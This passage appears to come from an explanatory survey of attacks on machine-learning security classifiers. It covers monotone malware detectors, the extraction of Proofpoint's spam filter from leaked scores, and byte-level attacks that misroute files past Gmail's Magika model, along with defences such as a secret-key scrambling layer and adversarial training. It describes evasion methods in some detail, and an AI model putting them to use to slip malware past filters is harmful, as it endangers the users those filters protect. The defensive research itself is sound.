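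A neural network applies several layers of weighted sums, with a simple function after each. If no weight is negative and none of the functions decreases, the output cannot fall when an input rises. Constraining only some of the layers is risky. Herzog and colleagues removed the negative weights from just the last layer of an Android malware network. Its F1 fell from 37.5 to 17.5, and an attacker with full knowledge could still disguise all the malware it caught.

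Networks that read raw bytes are harder to constrain. Fleshman and colleagues applied non-negative weights to one such network, MalConv, and reported that the success rate of attacks fell to almost zero. However, *Mal2GCN* (2021) cites three later studies that fooled the constrained network by adding content. The constraint failed because the network's first layer replaces each byte with eight numbers from a learned table. Since byte values are codes rather than quantities, non-negative weights in the later layers cannot guarantee that added bytes will not lower the score.

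The features have to be monotone too. EMBER's features include the proportion of a file made up of each byte value, which an attacker can lower by adding other bytes. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* tested eight automated attacks on 200 malicious files. With EMBER features, ordinary boosted trees withstood every attack on 75.0% of the files, and the monotone version did so on 73.5%. With 40 features chosen because attackers can hardly reduce them, the ordinary trees withstood every attack on 99.0% of the files and the monotone trees on all of them.

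That last percentage point came with much weaker detection. On the 40 features, the chance that a random malicious file scored higher than a random benign one was 92.3% for the ordinary trees and 76.2% for the monotone ones. The researchers also tried keeping only the EMBER features that a set of recorded attacks had never reduced. No attack then succeeded against the ordinary trees, which scored 93.8% on the same measure. In these tests, careful choice of features gave most of the protection. Monotonicity added a proof that no attack, including those nobody has tried yet, can lower a file's score without reducing at least one feature.

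### The first large test and Microsoft's deployment

Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, measured how much accuracy such detectors lose, using 1.1 million Windows programs that VirusTotal had scanned between 2011 and 2014. They counted a program as malicious if at least four antivirus products flagged it. An earlier project had extracted about 200,000 yes-or-no features from these programs, some from the files and some by running them in an isolated environment.

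The researchers asked how easily a malware author could change each kind of feature, and in which direction. A program can easily open extra files but may stop working if it no longer opens the ones it needs, so they kept file operations as features. They dropped internet addresses, which an attacker can replace at will. An attacker can remove a digital signature much more easily than obtain one, so they reversed that feature to record the absence of a trusted signature. They turned counts into a series of yes-or-no features, such as whether the program opened at least 32 files. This left about 100,000 features.

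To imitate real use, the researchers trained detectors on 500,000 scans made before a given date and tested them on the next 40,000. They repeated this for five dates.

| Detector | Average detection rate | Average false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, all features | 74.6% | 0.9% |
| Monotone, reduced features | 61.9% | 1.0% |

At the company with a million files a day, the monotone detector would catch 619 of the 1,000 malicious files, compared with 746 for the ordinary one. Both would raise at least 9,000 false alarms. Incer and colleagues call the difference of about 13 percentage points the cost of security. However, the monotone detector also had only half the features, so the comparison does not show how much of the loss came from monotonicity.

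Both detectors' performance also declined quickly. The versions trained on scans from before March 2013 had false positive rates of about 1% at first and over 9% on scans from early 2014, so monotone detectors need regular retraining as much as other detectors do.

A company can use both kinds of detector. Incer and colleagues built a combined detector that raised an alarm if either the ordinary or the monotone detector did. Each needed a stricter threshold because their false alarms add up. In one test at these stricter thresholds, the monotone detector caught 56% of the malware, the ordinary one caught 69%, and the two together caught 73%, with a false positive rate of about 1%. The ordinary detector alone, with a looser threshold, caught 74% at a similar false positive rate, so the combination caught about one percentage point less when nobody was trying to evade detection. If every attacker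 padded their files, the combination would still catch the 56%, while the ordinary detector might catch almost nothing.

Microsoft adopted this arrangement in the antivirus software now known as Microsoft Defender. In a 2019 account crediting Incer and colleagues, Microsoft reported that it had deployed its first monotone models in late 2018 and then had three in use. They were linear models of the kind described above. They ran alongside the ordinary detectors, and another model combined the results. Microsoft found that the monotone models caught less malware overall but stopped some attacks that the other models missed. One of them was the only model to block malware on an average of 200,000 devices a month. Microsoft published no false positive rates and did not say how many devices the whole system protected, so the size of the gain is hard to judge.

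The account does show that criminals were already adding benign features to malware. Some had posed as legitimate businesses to obtain trusted digital signatures, and the ransomware LockerGoga carried one. A detector that counts a signature in a file's favour can miss such malware, but Microsoft's monotone models ignored signatures. These cases also reveal a weakness in Incer and colleagues' feature selection, which assumed that attackers could not obtain a trusted signature. Their list included only well-known signers with a clean record, but a monotone detector's reliability still depends on correct assumptions about what attackers can change.

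Microsoft also argued that its monotone models were key to preventing attacks like the one on Cylance. That follows mathematically for the models themselves, but Microsoft reported no test of the complete product. Its main models also ran in the cloud, a protection that Cylance's customers lacked at first. An attacker could not copy those models and would have to test malware where Microsoft could see it.

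### Keeping the strongest evidence

By 2026 the main obstacle was the loss of accuracy, and Herzog and colleagues traced part of that loss to the way detectors combine evidence. An ordinary network first adds up the contributions of all the features in a file. If one suspicious feature contributes 5 and ten harmless ones contribute −1 each, the total is −5, so the harmless features outweigh the suspicious one. Forbidding negative weights prevents this but also restricts what the network can learn.

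Herzog and colleagues instead treated detection as a multiple-instance learning problem. In this approach, a model judges a bag of items, and the bag counts as positive if at least one item in it is positive. Here the bag is an Android app and the items are its features, such as the permissions it requests. A small network φ, which may have negative weights, examines each feature separately and produces 200 numbers. For each of the 200 positions, the detector keeps only the largest number that any feature produced. The score of an app with the set of features *S* is then

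*f*(*S*) = *b* + Σⱼ *w*ⱼ · max φⱼ(*s*) over all *s* in *S*, with every *w*ⱼ ≥ 0.

In the small example above, the largest contribution is still 5 however many harmless features are added. Adding a feature can raise a maximum but cannot lower it, and since the weights *w*ⱼ are not negative, the score cannot fall either. Both the maximum and the non-negative weights are necessary. When the researchers took the maximum but allowed negative weights at the end, an attacker with full knowledge disguised 99.5% of the malware that the detector had caught.

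The second change concerned features that did not exist when the detector was trained. Older Android detectors use a fixed list of perhaps 10,000 features and ignore everything else. In the data Herzog and colleagues used, 85% of the distinct features in the test period had never appeared in the training year. Their detector turns the text of any feature into numbers with a language model, so it can use new features.

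This also reduces the forwarded-spam problem, in which a benign item contains everything that made a malicious one suspicious. Herzog and colleagues estimate that the problem affects 32% of malware when a detector uses 10,000 features, 14% when it uses 100,000 and 3% when it uses all of them. The monotone detector's F1 rose from 35.0 with 10,000 features to 38.4 with all of them, the figure reported in the previous section.

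The researchers trained the detectors on apps from 2021 and tested them on apps from July 2022 to December 2024. Each month, they updated each detector with the correct labels for the 400 apps it was least certain about. The table gives F1 for four designs. In the middle column, an attacker with full knowledge has disguised all the malware, including the malware used for the monthly updates.

| Design | Ordinary version, no attack | Ordinary version, under attack | Monotone version, with or without attack |
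|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 30.5 | 0.0 | 23.6 |
| Boosted trees | 38.1 | 9.1 | 23.9 |
| Older neural network | 37.5 | 17.4 | 13.1 |
| New design | 48.1 | 36.7 | 38.4 |

Monotonicity makes the linear model and the trees perform considerably worse in normal use but clearly better under attack. The older neural network is an exception. Its monotone version did worse than the ordinary version under attack, and its guarantee against evasion has little value because it misses most malware anyway.

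The new monotone detector outperforms even the ordinary versions of the three older designs. Under attack, its narrow lead over its own ordinary version depends on analysts finding and labelling disguised malware. When the attacker also made the malware look so clearly benign that the detector was unlikely to select it for labelling, the ordinary version's score fell further, to 30.3.

The false positive rate is harder to establish, because the published tables give F1 instead. About 9.5% of the apps in the test period were malware. At that share, a detector could score an F1 of 38.4 by catching 24% of the malware with no false alarms, or by catching 50% with a false positive rate of nearly 12%. The second detector would be useless to a company with a million files a day. The new design did better than the older ones on the same test, but the results don't show whether it is good enough to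 deploy.

### Removing, replacing and encrypting content

Monotonicity does not protect against an attacker who removes suspicious content. In the toy example, a spammer could replace "Claim your free prize now" with "Collect your complimentary gift today". If none of the new words has a positive weight, the score is zero and the filter delivers the message. The guarantee does not apply because the new message does not contain everything in the old one.

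The same change is harder to make to a program. Incer and colleagues argue that malware usually calls a system function or opens a file because it needs to, so its developer has to find another way to do the same job. They accept that this is probably possible. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* adds that it may require the source code, which criminals who rent or buy their malware often lack. The original developers have the source code and can make the change once for all their customers.

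Replacement is a particular problem because software often offers two ways to do the same thing. If an attacker swaps one system function for an equivalent, the count of the first falls and the count of the second rises, so a monotone detector may lose evidence. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* partly addresses this by learning from examples of attacks which features can replace one another and combining them. A combined count of both functions does not change when an attacker swaps one for the other. A neural network that combined features in this way and used a monotone classifier withstood every attack on 96.0% of the files, compared with 82.0% for an ordinary network, and was slightly better at telling malware from benign files. But it can learn only the replacements that occur in its examples.

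Encryption removes much more at once. Malware authors commonly use packers, which compress or encrypt a program and unpack it when it runs, so little of the original is visible to a detector that scans the file. Fleshman and colleagues left packed malware out of their study and recommended running it to analyse it. Incer and colleagues treated the use of any packer as a suspicious feature and took many of their other features from the program's behaviour.

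*Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* applies monotone detection to logs of a program's behaviour, so that each new line in the log can only raise the estimated probability that the program is malicious. Malware therefore cannot lower its score, or cancel an alarm it has already triggered, by adding harmless activity. However, some malware checks whether it is in a test environment and does nothing suspicious there, which leaves the detector with no evidence against it.

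Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers*, tried to cover limited removals as well as additions. They treated a PDF file as a tree of objects and trained a network to classify it correctly even if an attacker inserted or deleted a small number of whole branches. The training method calculates an upper limit on the damage that any such change could do, then adjusts the network to reduce that limit. They could prove that an average of 92.27% of the malicious test files would stay detected across three kinds of change. The false positive rate was 0.56%, while the best ordinary PDF detectors stay under 0.1%. At a million files a day, that difference would add more than 4,500 false alarms.

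Attackers who went beyond those limits could still fool the network, but Chen and colleagues' automated attacks needed up to 21 times as many insertions, deletions and other changes as against ordinary detectors. That is an obstacle for someone who edits files by hand, but a smaller one for an attacker whose software makes the changes and checks the result.

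## Attacks prepared on a copy: Proofpoint's email filter and Gmail's file-type model

Skylight Cyber could study Cylance's model because the product installed it on customers' computers. If a company keeps its model private, attackers may still be able to build a copy and prepare their attack on that. Will Pearce and Nick Landers did this in 2019 with an email filter from the security company Proofpoint, and presented the work at the DerbyCon security conference. In their summary, reproduced in the AI Incident Database's *Proofpoint Functional Extraction* (2019), they say they collected emails that the filter had scored and trained a "copy-cat model" on them.

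### Spam scores that outsiders could read

Every email carries a header, a set of technical lines that mail programs normally hide. Proofpoint's filter wrote its spam scores there so that customers could see how it had rated a message. Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) explains that outsiders could obtain these scores by writing to an address that did not exist. If the filter let the message through, another mail server might return it to the sender with the scores still attached. The sender would then have both the text of the message and the score that Proofpoint's model had given it.

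NIST added the flaw to the US government's vulnerability database on 30 March 2020. According to NIST's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020), an attacker who collected such scores could build a copy of the model and use it to write malicious emails that scored well. AVID (2023), a database of weaknesses in AI systems, adds that the researchers used what they learned from the copy to get past the live filter. Neither source reports how often this worked.

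### Copying a model from its answers

Pearce and Landers's technique is model extraction. Suppose an attacker has collected messages *x*₁ to *xₙ* and the filter's scores for them, *s*₁ to *sₙ*. The attacker trains a new model *g* to reproduce those scores, for example by making this sum as small as possible:

Σᵢ (*g*(*x*ᵢ) − *s*ᵢ)².

The attacker trains the copy, *g*, in the ordinary way, except that the target supplies the labels. Pearce (2021), in *Zen And The Art Of Adversarial ML*, lists only two requirements, some initial data and a way to submit inputs and observe the outputs. The attacker can then mount a white-box attack on *g*. The attack may still fail to transfer to the original, but the copy need not match the original on every email. For a spammer, a copy that correctly identified a few dozen words that lower the score would be enough.

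Exact scores make copying much easier. In the toy spam filter from the first section, the threshold is 3.0 and "Claim your free prize now" scores 5.3. A spammer could add ordinary words one at a time.

| Words added | Score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| none | 5.3 | blocked |
| meeting | 4.4 | blocked |
| meeting, attached | 3.7 | blocked |
| meeting, attached, Thursday | 3.1 | blocked |
| meeting, attached, Thursday, regards | 2.6 | delivered |

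A spammer who can read the scores finds the weight of each added word by subtraction, so four additions reveal four weights. A spammer who sees only the verdicts cannot tell the first four messages apart. The fifth verdict shows that the four words together are enough to change the verdict, but the spammer would need more test messages to learn which word changed the score most. The attackers in Lowd and Meek's experiments saw only verdicts and still found effective words, using tens of thousands of messages.

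### Proofpoint's reply

Proofpoint accepted that the flaw affected every version of its email product but rated its severity low, at 3.7 out of 10. The copied score was an intermediate result from a spam engine that played no part in detecting viruses, and the product did not use the score directly to block mail. Proofpoint also updated its spam rules every five minutes. Most customers ran a newer engine alongside the old one, which adjusted its scoring continuously and separately for each recipient. Proofpoint said that this made the newer engine impossible to copy from a batch of old scores.

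As a fix, Proofpoint advised customers to have the filter reject mail to nonexistent addresses, so that no scored message would bounce back. Customers could also stop the filter from writing scores into headers. Proofpoint said this would not make the product less effective, since the scores were mainly for customers' other software to read.

These points make a copy less useful, though by an unknown amount. An intermediate score can still predict the final decision well. Frequent rule changes make a copy outdated, but how quickly depends on how much each update changes the scores of ordinary words, and Proofpoint gave no figures. Citing Proofpoint's own statement, Raff and colleagues concluded that the filter needed no further protection because the researchers had not attacked the other parts of the system.

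Raff and colleagues doubt that model theft makes sense in general. A stolen model is at best as good as the original, and they ask why a thief would not simply build a new one. They give the example of a translation service that researchers had copied for one pair of languages. A thief who wanted the whole product would have to repeat that work more than 5,000 times. The argument is persuasive about a competitor who wants to sell the copy, but it applies less well to someone who wants to evade a filter, who doesn't need the copy to be as good as the original.

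### What hiding the scores achieves

MITRE's *Discover AI Model Outputs*, an entry in a widely used catalogue of attacks on AI, describes the general weakness, in which a system's logs or replies include scores it does not need to reveal. Hiding the scores takes little effort and forces an attacker to send many more test messages. Those messages pass through the defender's system, where staff can watch for unusual patterns and limit how many one sender may submit.

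Hiding a model's scores does not stop an attacker from preparing an attack elsewhere. OWASP's *Input threats*, guidance from a software security foundation, recommends concealing a model's confidence, except against attackers who can use the same model or a similar one. MITRE's full *ATLAS* catalogue (2020) notes that defenders have difficulty stopping offline preparation. It adds that if a company has published any part of the model it runs, attackers can use that part directly.

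Google had done this with a model that helped to protect Gmail. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System to Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, October 2025) showed that changing a handful of bytes could defeat the model. All ten researchers did the work at Google or Google DeepMind, and seven had helped to develop the model they attacked.

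### The model that chose Gmail's scanners

The model, Magika, identifies a file's type, such as a PDF document, a Windows program or a piece of JavaScript, but does not detect malware. *Magika* (2024), the paper that introduced it, explains that security systems need to know a file's type because antivirus services have specialised scanners for different types, which use too much computing power to run on every file. File extensions are unreliable because they are easy to change or remove, and older identification tools depend on handwritten rules that a single extra space can break.

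Magika reads three 512-byte slices of a file, from the beginning, middle and end, and picks the most likely of 113 file types. Its developers trained it on 24 million files from the code-sharing site GitHub and VirusTotal. Its average F1 on 1.2 million test files was 99%, 12 percentage points higher than that of the best older tool. Google put it into Gmail and Google Drive, where it processed hundreds of billions of files a week. Google reported that 11% more files reached its specialised scanners for malicious documents because of Magika.

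The test was weak evidence of how Magika would perform against an attacker. Its developers had excluded every VirusTotal file that any antivirus product flagged, because malware often disguises its type and might have been mislabelled. This was a sensible way to get clean training data, but it meant that the 99% figure was based mostly on harmless files. The developers had said that they did not design Magika to resist attack, and had invited others to try attacking it. Gmail added it anyway, alongside its existing file-type tools, because it was more accurate on many important types.

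Nasr and colleagues describe Gmail's checks as a sequence. A fast scan compares each attachment with signatures of known malware. If it finds nothing, Magika and the other file-type tools decide which specialised scanner should examine the attachment. If these tools send a malicious PDF to the scanner for Windows programs, that scanner looks for signs of a malicious program and finds none. The PDF scanner might easily have caught the file but never receives it, so the file can be missed even though both scanners are working correctly.

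A little arithmetic shows how much this matters. Let *r* be the share of malicious files that an attacker manages to misroute, *d* the detection rate of the right scanner and *w* that of the wrong one. Then

share of malware detected = (1 − *r*)*d* + *rw*.

The table assumes that the wrong scanner catches 5% of the malware it receives. All of the rates are invented.

| Share of malware sent to the wrong scanner | Detected if the right scanner catches 99% | Detected if the right scanner catches 99.9% |
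|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99.0% | 99.9% |
| 20% | 80.2% | 80.9% |
| 90% | 14.4% | 14.5% |

Once an attacker can fool the router most of the time, improving the scanners is nearly useless. For example, adversarial training or a monotone design for the PDF scanner would not help, since both protect a detector only against files that reach it.

### Thirteen changed bytes

At the time, Gmail's file-type model used the parameters Google had published. Nasr and colleagues guessed this and checked it by sending files through Gmail, with the Gmail team's permission, and comparing the results with those of the public version. They therefore did not need to build a copy and could prepare a white-box attack using their own computers.

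They adapted a method that other researchers had developed for manipulating language models. It uses the target model's parameters to estimate which bytes affect the answer most, tries replacements for those bytes, keeps the best one and repeats. Their test set had 1,130 files, ten for each of the 113 types. In the first experiment, the researchers could change any byte, even if the file no longer opened. Changing five bytes was enough to make Magika misidentify 90% of the files.

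Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of a file, even if the file runs to several megabytes, so the attacker can ignore the rest. Five bytes are about 0.3% of what it reads. The researchers note that this proportion is in line with attacks on other kinds of model.

In the next experiment, the altered files had to remain valid, so that an operating system would still recognise them and the programs that open them would still find everything in the right place. The researchers could therefore change only bytes that those programs ignore. They tested seven common formats: PDF, ZIP, Word, Excel, Linux programs, PNG images and JavaScript. They fooled Magika 90% of the time by changing 13 bytes, and every time when there was no limit. Word and Excel files needed the most changes.

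These figures measure success against Magika alone, not how often malware reached an inbox. The 90% result for valid files comes from the seven formats, not all 113. The researchers confirmed that the malware still worked in the files from their Gmail demonstration. For the other files, they assumed it did because they had not changed anything it needed to run.

The number of changed bytes is a poor measure of an attacker's effort, because in most common binary formats an attacker can freely alter more than 1,000 of the first 2,048 bytes. Nasr and colleagues concede this and use the count mainly to compare defences.

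### Sending malware through Gmail

The researchers then tried to send a malicious file through Gmail itself, which had several other protections. Gmail refuses any attachment whose name ends in ".exe", the usual extension for a Windows program. It also appeared to send every file ending in ".pdf" to the PDF scanner, however Magika classified it. They therefore used a PDF with its extension removed. They chose a sample from VirusTotal that popular antivirus products did not detect, so that signatures would not stop it, and altered it to mislead both Magika and older file-type tools. Gmail delivered it to a second account they controlled.

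The demonstration proves that the weakness affected the working service as well as the model. However, it used only one file, so it gives no estimate of the attack's success rate. Removing the extension may also prevent the file from opening on the recipient's computer. The researchers' PDF opened normally on Ubuntu, a version of Linux that relatively few people use on their desktops. On other systems, the attacker might have to persuade the victim to restore the extension, which would make some people suspicious.

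The extension rule needed no machine learning, yet it limited the attack more than anything in Magika did. Raff and colleagues recommend handwritten rules like this one, which an attacker cannot get around without giving something up. The rule could not replace Magika, because many harmless files also arrive with missing or wrong extensions, and Gmail still has to decide what to do with them.

### Making the private model different

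Google could have stopped the white-box attack by running a private model with different parameters. Nasr and colleagues asked how different the private model would have to be. They assumed that the attacker knows Magika's design and training code and can collect similar files to train surrogate models, but does not have the private model's parameters or any secret settings. They gathered about 20 million files for their own surrogates.

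They first retrained the same design from a different random starting point. With ten changed bytes, an attack prepared on one of these models succeeded against another 35% of the time, compared with 90% for the white-box attack. Raff and colleagues cite a similar figure, at most 33%, from earlier research on attackers with incomplete knowledge, and give it as one reason they think the danger is modest.

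But an attacker can train more than one surrogate. A change that fools a single model may exploit an accident of its training. If the same change fools many models with different starting points, it probably exploits something they all learned, which the private model has probably learned too. Adding even one more surrogate noticeably improved the attack, and with many, it worked almost as well as an attack on the private model itself.

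Next, the researchers gave the private model a different architecture, changing the number or size of its layers. Attacks from a single surrogate transferred less often than before. The attacker again trained several surrogates, this time with varied architectures, and looked for changes that fooled them all. A surrogate needed only 95% accuracy to be used. Training each extra model takes computing time, so this defence may deter an attacker with few resources.

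A more promising idea was to hide which parts of the file the model reads. The private model still took 1,536 bytes in three slices, but from secret positions up to a few hundred bytes away from the published ones. Altering a byte outside the slices would achieve nothing, so attacks prepared on a single surrogate succeeded much less often. But the slices could be in only a limited number of places, so an attacker could train surrogates with many different slice positions. With up to 4,096 surrogates, the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time. An adaptive attacker could use less computing by sending test files to the service and using its responses to narrow down the positions.

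None of these measures made the model less accurate on ordinary files, but adversarial training did, as it does for most models. The researchers trained the model on files altered to fool the public model. Accuracy on unaltered files fell from 99% to 97% when the training attacks changed ten bytes, and to below 90% when they changed 15. Attackers still succeeded nearly every time when they changed more bytes than the training had allowed for.

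At 100 billion files a week, a fall in accuracy from 99% to 97% would mean 2 billion more misidentified files a week, although the true number would depend on which file types people send. Raff and colleagues offer a test of whether such a loss is worth accepting. If a model has accuracy *A*, a robust version loses *z*, and all errors are equally harmful, the robust version is better only when the share of inputs that are attacks exceeds *z*/*A*. For Magika that is 0.02/0.99, or about 2% of all files, even if the robust version stopped every attack. Letting malware through does far more harm than misidentifying a photo, so the real threshold is lower. Still, Nasr and colleagues did not pursue this defence further.

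They also tried to make the public model a misleading guide to the private one. A model's gradient shows, for each input byte, which way to change it to alter the answer most. If the two models' gradients point in similar directions, an attack on one will often work on the other. The defence, which Hong, Carlini and Kurakin had proposed, gives the public model some extra training to make its gradients differ. The training minimises

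error in naming file types + λ × similarity between the two models' gradients,

where λ sets how much weight the similarity receives. The public model remained about as accurate as before, and attacks prepared on it transferred less well. But the method was no secret. An attacker could give further surrogates the same kind of training, and the number of bytes needed for a 90% success rate then dropped sharply.

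### Scrambling the file with a secret key

Hiding the slice positions had failed because an attacker could search through the possibilities. Nasr and colleagues instead used the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), a cipher whose secret key has at least 2¹²⁸ possible values, far too many to search. AES scrambles data in blocks of 16 bytes, using repeated rounds that substitute bytes, move them around and mix them together. Magika's 1,536 input bytes make 96 blocks. The new private model scrambles each block before reading it, and Google trained it on files scrambled with the same key.

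The researchers used a single round of AES because the model would find few patterns to learn in files encrypted with full AES, where changing one bit of a block changes all of it unpredictably. One round leaves enough of the pattern to recognise a file type, and the same 16 bytes always produce the same scrambled block, so the standard opening of a PDF still looks the same each time. Extra rounds made the model much less accurate, as did a version of AES in which each block depends on the one before. One round reduced accuracy only slightly and added less than a millionth of a second per file.

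To test the defence, the researchers gave an imaginary attacker 512 surrogates, each with its own random key, and looked for changes that fooled all of them. Changing 50 bytes fooled the private model only 20% of the time, whereas changing 13 bytes had fooled the undefended model 90% of the time. In the routing example above, cutting the attack's success rate from 90% to 20% would raise the share of malware detected from 14.4% to 80.2%. Google put the new model into Gmail, where the published attacks no longer worked.

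The key helps Gmail because the attacker's calculations are based on bytes scrambled with a different key. On a surrogate, the attacker can find a change that makes a scrambled PDF resemble a scrambled Windows program. Gmail's key turns the same change into different bytes, which need not resemble a Windows program. Using more surrogates helps the attacker less than before, since 512 keys are a negligible sample of the 2¹²⁸ possible keys and have little in common to exploit.

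An attacker who has the private model doesn't face this difficulty, because they can run the whole calculation, including the scrambling, and see how each change affects the result. Nasr and colleagues say their defence would not stop this. It would not have helped Cylance either, because the key would have been on customers' computers along with the model, and someone would have extracted it.

The key also does not stop an attacker who tests files on Gmail itself and keeps whatever works. In the researchers' experiments, direct attacks on the private model succeeded more often than attacks transferred from surrogates. In practice, an outsider would learn only whether Gmail had delivered a message, and would have to make every attempt on Google's system. The key therefore prevents attackers from preparing in private, but does not make the model better at recognising a disguised file.

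Security engineers have long distrusted systems that are safe only while nobody knows how they work. This defence is better because Google can publish the whole method and keep only the key secret. But replacing a leaked key would take more work than replacing a password, because Google would have to retrain the model on files scrambled with the new key. A single AES round is also much too weak to protect a message from anyone who can see both the original and the scrambled version. It works here only because outsiders never see the scrambled bytes.

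### Whether the model is still the weakest part

Nasr and colleagues wanted to make Magika hard enough to fool that it would no longer be the weakest part of Gmail's defences. They did not try to make it impossible to fool, which researchers had failed to do for any model in more than a decade of trying. Their aim was reasonable for an engineer, because an attacker will take the easiest way in, and strengthening the other parts is wasted effort until that way is closed.

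It is hard to tell whether they achieved it. The attack could succeed more often than the 20% measured at 50 bytes, because most formats leave room for hundreds more changes, and the researchers found that altering many bytes at random could still fool the defended model. An attacker can also send several versions. If each had an independent 20% chance of going to the wrong scanner, there would be an 89% chance that at least one of ten did, but the versions would probably not be independent, and each would still have to pass Gmail's other checks.

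More importantly, showing that Magika is no longer the weakest part would require measuring how hard it is to get past the other parts, for example by writing a malicious PDF that the PDF scanner misses. The study says this usually takes laborious work but does not measure it. No outside team has reported testing the keyed model either, so the evidence for the defence comes from the people who designed it.

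The study makes a stronger case about where to look for weaknesses. Someone listing Gmail's malware detectors might well have left out Magika, which only identifies file types. Nasr and colleagues expect that as machine-learning models become common parts of larger systems, more of them will be used where nobody thinks of them as security controls. They urge researchers to attack complete systems in use instead of isolated models in hypothetical systems.

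### Publishing a model that guards something

Google's decision to publish Magika made the attack much easier, which Nasr and colleagues do not dispute. They argue that publication also let researchers study and repair a real system, and they hope others will publish more security tools. Their own experience only partly supports this argument. Most of them already worked with or on Magika at Google, and the Gmail team helped them, so they could have found the flaw even in an unpublished model, though outsiders could not have done so as easily.

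Running the published model in Gmail caused more of the problem than publishing it did. The researchers argue that, after the repair, downloading the public version gives an attacker no advantage against Gmail's. This claim concerns transfer attacks, and their experiments support it within the limits already described. They released the defence code, which is safe as long as the key stays secret, but withheld the attack code, which universities may request.

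Gmail's key protects only Google. According to Google's *Announcing Magika 1.0* (2025), published a month after the study, the public tool was being downloaded more than a million times a month, and the new version recognised over 200 file types. Google's *Magika* project page shows that in July 2026 the model was still public and still helped route files in Gmail, Drive and Safe Browsing. Many people who download it only want to sort files and don't need to worry about attackers. But a company that uses the public version to choose which malware scanners check each file is in the same position as Gmail before the repair, because an attacker can read all of the model's parameters.

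## Malware classifiers trained on attacks

Adversarial training, unlike the secret key in Gmail's file-type model, tries to make a detector better at recognising disguised files. The defender attacks their own detector, then trains it on the disguised files from those attacks, correctly labelled. *REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026) calls this one of the few defences that have consistently worked in experiments. How well it works in practice depends on whether the defender trained on the kinds of attack that criminals later use.

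### Training against the worst case

Ordinary training looks for the parameters θ that give a detector the smallest average error on its training files. Adversarial training first lets an imaginary attacker change each file, then minimises the error on the result:

min over θ of E [ max over *x*′ in Δ(*x*) of *L*(*f*(*x*′; θ), *y*) ].

*x* is a file's list of features and *y* is its correct label. Δ(*x*) is the set of altered versions that the attacker may produce, and *f*(*x*′; θ) is the detector's score for one of them. The loss *L* grows as that score moves away from the correct label, and E is the average over the training files. The inner step (max) finds the attacker's best disguise for each file, and the outer step (min) adjusts the detector to catch it. Training alternates between the two steps because each adjustment may change the attacker's best disguise.

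Suppose the defender trains the toy spam filter on attacks that can add "meeting", "attached", "Thursday" and "regards", and this training halves the negative weights of those four words. The threshold is still 3.0.

| Message | Score before training | Score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Spam: "Claim your free prize now" | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| The same spam with the four words added | 2.6 | 3.95 |
| School: "Free prize draw Thursday, regards" | 2.6 | 3.15 |
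| The spam with three other words, each weighted −0.8 | 2.9 | 2.9 |

The retrained filter blocks the padded spam, but it now blocks the school's message too. It still delivers spam padded with ordinary words that the defender left out of Δ(*x*). Malware detectors have both problems, and their Δ(*x*) is much harder to choose.

### Choosing the changes to train on

For images, researchers usually let Δ(*x*) contain every picture in which no pixel differs from *x* by more than a small amount ε. Because every list of pixel values is a valid picture, a computer can find a good disguise in a few steps by following the model's gradient.

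Most lists of software features do not correspond to a working program, so a defender who wants realistic examples has to alter real malware and extract its features again. This can take far longer than the training itself. In *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, Li, Akil and Bertino (2026) updated a Windows malware detector once a month. An ordinary update took about 15 minutes, but one that also trained on disguised versions of all the malware took 18.4 hours, including 17.7 hours to disguise the older malware.

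The framework of Pierazzi and colleagues helps to define the right set of changes. The attacker applies a sequence of changes **T** to a program *z* to get a new program **T**(*z*). The four conditions from the first section become requirements on **T**. The attacker must be able to make every change in it, and the new program must still work, look plausible and survive cleaning. The last condition means that *A*(**T**(*z*)) = **T**(*z*) for every cleaning step *A*, such as deleting unused code.

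Earlier attacks on malware detectors often failed to meet at least one of the four conditions. Pierazzi and colleagues describe an attack that only added entries to the list of components and permissions an Android app declares. A defender could spot and remove those entries because the app never used them. Another attack broke most of the apps it changed.

The framework also accounts for the side effects of inserted code. If the attacker calculates that adding δ to a file's features would fool the detector, the new program will actually have the features

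φ(**T**(*z*)) = *x* + δ + η,

where η stands for the side effects. They may help or hurt the attacker, who usually can't calculate them in advance.

Pierazzi and colleagues proved that a working disguise can exist only if some permitted change to the features would fool the detector. If the attacker can also produce any permitted feature change in a real program, then such a change guarantees that a working disguise exists. A defender could therefore train entirely in the feature space, provided that Δ(*x*) included every feature change attackers can make. But a set that broad would also include many impossible changes, and resisting those could reduce accuracy for no benefit.

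### An Android experiment and its retest

Pierazzi and colleagues attacked two Android malware detectors, neither of which had been trained on attacks. The first was Drebin, a well-known linear classifier that gives each feature a weight, much like the spam filter. The second was a hardened version of Drebin that spreads its weights more evenly, so that an attacker has to change more features. The apps in the experiment dated from 2017 and 2018, and roughly 10% were malicious.

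The researchers assumed an attacker who knew everything about the detector and disguised malware by adding code taken from benign apps, which would never run. Drebin caught 5,330 of the 5,952 malicious test apps and the hardened version caught 4,108. The researchers tried the attack on every app that each detector caught, and every modified app that their software managed to produce evaded detection. Inserting the code usually took less than 100 seconds and never more than about 33 minutes.

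Hardening made the detector much worse at ordinary detection and did not stop the attack. It forced the attacker to change more features, but this took little extra effort because one piece of inserted code can change many features at once. Pierazzi and colleagues concluded that counting changed features overestimates how robust a detector is.

The 100% figure leaves out apps on which the software crashed, and the researchers checked only that the altered apps would install and start. In *DroidBreaker*, Scano, Soi and colleagues (2026) reran the original code and tested the results more thoroughly. The code built only 4 of 100 apps against Drebin, none of which worked, and built none against the hardened version. After two repairs to the code, all the disguised apps evaded detection and installed. But when they ran 50 of these apps on a phone and compared their activity with that of the originals,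 only 32 behaved the same way, according to their table (their text says 38).

The retest weakens the claim that attackers could already mass-produce such malware in 2019. The detectors were still vulnerable, since Scano and colleagues' own attack also evaded both and kept 46 of 50 apps working. Broken apps are also a problem for adversarial training, because a detector trained on them may learn to recognise files that no criminal would send.

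### Attacks that the defender did not train on

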